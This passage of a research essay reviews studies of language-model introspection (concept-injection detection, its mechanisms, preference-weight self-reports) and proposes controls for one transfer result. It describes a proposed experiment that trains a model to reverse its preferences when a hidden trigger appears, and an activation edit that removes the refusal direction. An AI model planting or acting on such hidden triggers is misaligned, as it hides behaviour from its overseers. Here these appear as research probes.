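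The models could answer only "injection" or "nothing", so they may have chosen "injection" for any odd state because it was the closest answer available. Singh and colleagues therefore added an answer saying that the prompt had caused the odd state. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. The models can't reliably tell where a disturbance came from, but they may still detect that there is one, which would mean they had noticed something about their own state.

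Models are also bad at identifying what they have detected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two very large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials at its best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had detected some of the content, its wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concept.

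Lederman and Mahowald also made the model appear to have said the concept word earlier in the conversation. This helped it name the concept much more than it helped it detect the injection, which suggests that detection and naming work separately. Their control questions give another reason for caution, because at one setting the injected Qwen model also claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, though at some layers it clearly said this about itself more often.

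Lederman and Mahowald think a model names the right concept only because the injection makes it likely to mention that concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on six models that can read images. Gemma 3 27B gave the exact concept word in 31.3% of trials when asked about injected thoughts, but in only 3.3% when asked for the first word that came to mind. A tendency to say the word can't easily explain this difference, because the injection was the same. But a model's default word can depend heavily on the wording of the request, so one alternative wording is a weak baseline.

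The other five models provided no such evidence. One reported 61% of injections but named only 3.3% of the concepts. Gemma detected the concept, named it and kept it separate from the image in 34.7% of trials with a blank image, but in only 2.7% with a picture of an unrelated object. When the injection was stronger, it often reported the concept as something it could see.

### How detection works

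*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection of injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B to a chain of internal features. Some features in layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions. They suppress later features that normally make the model answer "no". When the researchers returned those later features to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate at which the model named the concept when made to guess fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, which again suggests that detection and naming use separate mechanisms.

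A simple tendency to say yes can't fully explain these results. If the difference between the patterns for two concepts worked only by pushing the model towards "yes", reversing it should push the model towards "no". But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both with the original difference and with its reverse. The model may also be able to detect more than it usually reports. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests from its activations raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%.

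In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text and asked the model to name the place or answer "none", rather than answer yes or no. Three small models averaged 44% to 66% correct, compared with 10% by chance, though the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well. One group of attention heads, components that move information between words, affected whether a model reported a place at all, and one or two others influenced which place it named.

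These studies provide good evidence that models detect some injections through internal processes, but the models could still just be noticing an anomaly. They don't notice every anomaly, though. Zou and colleagues found that models could not locate random patterns of the same size, or concept words placed in the text itself. They argue that detecting an anomaly counts as introspective access if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't merely translate it into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence of second-order computation, so the disagreement is partly about how to define introspective access.

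### Detecting a state and describing a disposition

Detecting an injected state is a different ability from describing a disposition, so success or failure at one doesn't establish whether a model has the other. An injection is a brief disturbance that doesn't fit what the model is doing. A mechanism that detects such disturbances would not detect a preference for quiet hotel rooms, because that preference is part of how the model normally works.

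Lindsey nevertheless suspects that a similar mechanism is partly behind both abilities. But a model may use several mechanisms even to report on passing states. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected thoughts best when they were injected about two thirds of the way through the network. Another task tested whether the model would accept a word the researchers had inserted into its response as one it had meant to say, and injections slightly past the halfway point worked best for that.

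Atkinson and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one of which describes its preferences far better than the other. Injecting concepts into both would directly test whether describing preferences and detecting injections use the same mechanism. If they do, the better reporter should probably also detect more injections, without making more false reports. If both versions detect injections equally well, learning to describe a preference probably doesn't depend on getting better at detecting them.

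## Checking one transfer result against every account

Singh and colleagues call Plunkett and colleagues' experiments "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". They also take the improvement in GPT-4o's reports about its native weights, from .46 to .71, as a sign that report training generalises. But most of the protection against other explanations that they credit comes from choosing the weights at random, and the native weights weren't chosen that way. This result most needs checking because developers want to ask about native dispositions.

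### What the random weights don't protect

The base models failed to guess the instilled weights, which ruled out common sense as an explanation for accurate reports of them. The equivalent check for native weights would be to ask a model that had no part in the choices how Jean Valjean weighs the price and portion size of a cereal, then correlate its guesses with GPT-4o's native weights. Plunkett and colleagues report no such check, but the guesses would probably correlate fairly well. Valjean went to prison for stealing a loaf of bread, so most readers of *Les Misérables* would expect him to want a large, cheap portion. GPT-4o may rely on the same expectation both when it chooses his cereal and when it reports his weights in a separate conversation.

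Report training raised the correlations for native weights by .25 and .30 in the two models (95% interval .21 to .35 for the overall effect), compared with .20 and .25 for instilled weights. The larger gains for native weights are a slight hint that the models had also learned to make better use of common sense, since learning only to read off their weights would not obviously help more with the native ones. But the intervals overlap, and the models had trained on reports for all 100 original characters before the native test, compared with 50 before the instilled-weight test.

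Plunkett and colleagues also seem to have measured the native choices only once, before the report training. Blandfort and Pawar found that such training can change behaviour, so the .71 may come from comparing reports made after training with choices made before it. Measuring the choices again could strengthen the case for introspection. If some weights had shifted and the reports fitted the new weights better than the old, the models would be doing what Guo and colleagues observed with exam hints. Guo and colleagues saw this only when the explanations used in training were close enough to the model's own behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues' training answers may have met that condition, since the intended weights correlated at .84 with the ones GPT-4o had learned.

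### Whose preferences the model reports

The instructions tell the model to make hypothetical decisions on behalf of other people or characters. The report question asks it to imagine being the character and to rate how heavily it weighted each attribute when making its decision, although it has made no decision in that conversation. A model could take this as a question about how it chooses for Valjean, or as a question about Valjean. Atkinson and colleagues, who use almost the same prompt, describe the task as stating the preferences the character would have.

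For instilled weights, the ambiguity matters little. Nothing in Shakespeare indicates how Macbeth feels about natural light in a flat, so the model can only get his preference from its fine-tuning. But when asked how Valjean would choose a cereal, a model that thinks only about the novel may give the same numbers as one that examines how it chooses.

Calling the answer a self-report is still reasonable, because the experimenters score it against what the model does. But an actor who explains how her Lady Macbeth thinks may be describing her own performance or just the part, and one could tell which by looking at the scenes she plays unusually. Experimenters could likewise pick the characters for whom GPT-4o's choices differ most from other models' choices and score the reports on those alone. They would have to pick the characters using half of the choices and score the reports against the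 other half. Otherwise, they would mostly be selecting characters whose differences are measurement error.

Leaving out the characters would remove the ambiguity. Plunkett and colleagues later did this and got similar results, but they don't report testing native weights in those runs. Common sense would also remain a possible explanation.

### How each account explains the rise

If wording cues produced the rise, the report training taught the models to guess more accurately from attribute names such as "price" and "guest rating". The random answers in the training are some evidence against this, but nobody has measured how well the names alone predict the native weights. A researcher could give a predictor the product and the five attribute names, but not the character, and then control for its guesses.

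A predictor that also knows the character can use general knowledge. GPT-4o may already have had sensible beliefs about Valjean and learned from the report training to use them more fully when rating attributes. Plunkett and colleagues could have tested this by asking the model how heavily AI systems in general would weigh price when choosing cereal for Valjean. Their code repository includes the 100 new decision contexts, so other researchers could still put the questions to other models and check which model's weights each model's reports fit best.

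The report training also gave the models a template for their answers, including what the numbers mean. The prompt asks for weights from −100 to 100 but doesn't explain that a negative number means wanting less of something. Suppose Valjean's true weights are 80 for portion size, 60 for calories, 20 for sweetness, −40 for cooking time and −90 for price. If a model represents the size of each weight exactly but treats the scale as a measure of importance, it will report 80, 60, 20, 40 and 90, which have a correlation of −.13 with the true weights. Learning to use minus signs would raise the correlation to 1 without teaching the model anything new about its choices.

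GPT-4o can't have been this confused. Reports that never used minus signs in this way would have had almost no correlation with random weights, and GPT-4o scored .54 on those before any report training. But occasional confusion would still lower a score.

A shuffled-label control, which nobody has run on this experiment, would miss the effect. Shuffled answers contain negative numbers but don't connect them with attributes the model avoids, so the experimenters would conclude that the correct pairing had taught self-knowledge when it had taught the model what a minus sign means. Explaining the minus sign in the prompt from the start would be a simple fix. The experimenters should also calculate a correlation for each character and average the results, as Atkinson and colleagues do, so that using the scale more consistently across characters can't raise the score.

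A stored description could explain this result only if GPT-4o had acquired it in its original training. The experiment can't test whether the reports depend on the weights that drive the choices, because nobody changed the native weights. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* discusses experiments that change a model's state. It leaves aside experiments that only ask about features the model already has, on the grounds that these face different obstacles.

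In a funding application, Manifund's *Grant from ACX Grants 2025*, Morris and Plunkett have since proposed a test that does change the preferences. They would train a model to reverse its preferences when the prompt contains a hidden trigger, for example by favouring small flats over large ones. They would then ask the model to report its preference weights with the trigger present. They would regard a correct report of the altered preferences as compelling evidence that the model introspects as it decides. When they applied, they had one small working prototype.

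That seems too strong, because the training that installs the trigger could also teach the model that the trigger reverses everything. The model could then recall its usual weights and flip their signs. It would be more convincing if the trigger had side effects the experimenters hadn't intended, such as making the model indifferent to price for a few new characters, and the model reported those too.

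The Manifund application also includes a plan to measure native tendencies in many more contexts and train models to predict them. This training would make common sense harder to rule out as an explanation. Anybody could guess many of the correct answers, so the training would reward guessing, unlike training on random weights.

Researchers may already have the data to test self-simulation by checking whether the reported weights change with the options shown. Atkinson and colleagues asked for each character's weights 24 times, each time showing two randomly generated options. Both teams averaged the reports, which hides any such change.

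The best argument for introspection is that the same training improved reports about both the random and the native weights. Nobody could guess the random weights, and no fine-tuning covered the native ones. A model that had learned to read whatever weights drive its choices would improve on both. Stored descriptions might explain the gain on the random weights and general knowledge the gain on the native ones, but then it would be a coincidence that one round of training produced both gains. It would not be a coincidence if the training improved a step that both kinds of report need, such as turning "cares a lot about keeping the price down" into −90. The argument therefore counts against a mixture of stored descriptions and general knowledge, but not against a template.

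Singh and colleagues point out that even if the model reads its weights directly, it has privileged access only compared with an observer who sees a single prompt and can't sample the model's choices. Experimenters could measure this advantage by counting how many choices an observer has to see to make estimates as accurate as the model's reports. The reports save very little work if an observer needs only three choices, but they could be quite useful if it needs fifty.

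### How .71 can mean two things

A partial correlation can show how much of the .71 common beliefs might explain. Let r be the model's report, y its behaviour (here, its native weights) and g another model's generic guess about the same character. Then

r_ry.g = (r_ry − r_rg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_rg²)(1 − r_yg²))

The result is the correlation between the report and the behaviour after removing the part of each that the guess predicts linearly. Plunkett and colleagues provide only r_ry, so the other values here are invented.

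Suppose the other model's guesses correlate .70 with GPT-4o's weights and .95 with its reports. Then

(.71 − .95 × .70) / √((1 − .95²)(1 − .70²)) = .045 / .223 ≈ .20

Now suppose the guesses correlate only .40 with the weights and .50 with the reports:

(.71 − .50 × .40) / √((1 − .50²)(1 − .40²)) = .51 / .794 ≈ .64

In the first case, GPT-4o reports almost exactly what the other model would have guessed, and that guess predicts GPT-4o's choices nearly as well as the report does. In the second, the report contains a lot of information that the guess lacks. Squaring the partial correlations shows that the report accounts for about 4% of the variation in GPT-4o's choices that the guess leaves unexplained in the first case, and 41% in the second.

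To test whether the training raised accuracy, we also need the partial correlation before training. This table adds invented values for it.

| | Report and behaviour | Behaviour and guess | Report and guess | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly common belief, before | .46 | .70 | .62 | .05 |
| Mostly common belief, after | .71 | .70 | .95 | .20 |
| Mostly specific to the model, before | .46 | .40 | .50 | .33 |
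| Mostly specific to the model, after | .71 | .40 | .50 | .64 |

The published rise from .46 to .71 is the same in both cases. In the upper two rows, the model has mainly learned to report what others would guess. In the lower two, its reports are no closer than before to what others would guess, but they fit its behaviour much better.

The correlation between behaviour and guess would be informative on its own. A report that contains only common beliefs can't fit the choices better than those beliefs do, so common beliefs would have to predict GPT-4o's native weights with a correlation of at least .71 to explain the whole result.

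But one model's guesses are an imperfect measure of common beliefs, so controlling for them can make self-knowledge appear where there is none. Suppose common beliefs correlate .90 with the reports and .79 with the weights, which is enough to explain the .71 correlation between reports and weights. If the guesses correlate only .80 with those beliefs, they will correlate .72 with the reports and .63 with the weights. The partial correlation is then about .47, when a perfect measure of the beliefs would give zero.

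Averaging guesses from several models would reduce this error. The models should have had the same report training, so that they use the numbers in the same way. GPT-4o-mini had this training, but it is closely related to GPT-4o and may share some of its quirks, so controlling for its guesses alone could remove real self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar instead use the average of other models' measured behaviour, which they consider a stronger control than an outsider trained on a limited number of examples. With this control, models' reports from a description of the situation had a partial correlation of only .04 with behaviour (interval −.06 to .14). Those models had no report training, so the figure suggests how well a model's reports might track its behaviour before training, but not how much training could improve them.

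### Telling the accounts apart

The table shows what each account predicts for the native weights, assuming that account explains the whole rise. In the fourth row, the guesses come from several other models with the same report training.

| Possible result | Introspection | Self-simulation | Wording cues | General knowledge | Template | Stored description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rise remains when the prompt explains the scale and each character gets its own score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
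| Training on shuffled reports produces a similar rise | No | No | Yes | Either | Partly | No |
| The partial correlation rises after controlling for guesses from attribute names | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Either | Yes |
| The partial correlation rises after controlling for other models' guesses about the character | Yes | Yes | No | No | Either | Yes |
| The reported weights change with the options shown | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
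| The report reverses when experimenters reverse the preference inside the network | Yes | Yes | No | No | Either | No |

The template column contains "either" because a template can help a model express any information it already has, whether common sense or self-knowledge. If the model relies on general knowledge, shuffled training could produce either result, because the model might need correct examples to learn to think about the character. The last column assumes a description specific to GPT-4o. If the description only repeated what people generally believe about Valjean, the expected results would be the same as for general knowledge.

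Five of these six controls are enough to separate the accounts, and all five are necessary. Explaining the scale and scoring characters separately identifies a template effect. Guesses from attribute names distinguish wording cues from general knowledge, and other models' guesses distinguish general knowledge from a stored description. Showing different options distinguishes self-simulation from introspection, and reversing the preference distinguishes introspection from a stored description. The sixth control, shuffled training, isn't needed to separate the accounts, but it is worth running because it might reveal an unanticipated template effect. The real rise may have several causes, in which case the sizes of these effects will matter more than whether each one appears.

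Four of the five controls need only the models' answers. The fifth, reversing a preference, requires access to the network, so behaviour alone can't distinguish introspection from a sufficiently detailed stored description. Hidden triggers and unexpected side effects can make such a description less plausible, but one can always suppose that the model stored slightly more detail during training.

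Behavioural tests may also be unable to separate introspection from self-simulation. Changing the options in the prompt detects a model that simulates one choice between those options. But a model that internally simulated many choices and inferred its attribute weights from them would report the same weights whatever options the prompt showed. Behavioural tests can't separate introspection from general knowledge either when every model weighs an attribute the same way, because an accurate report about one model would be accurate about all of them.
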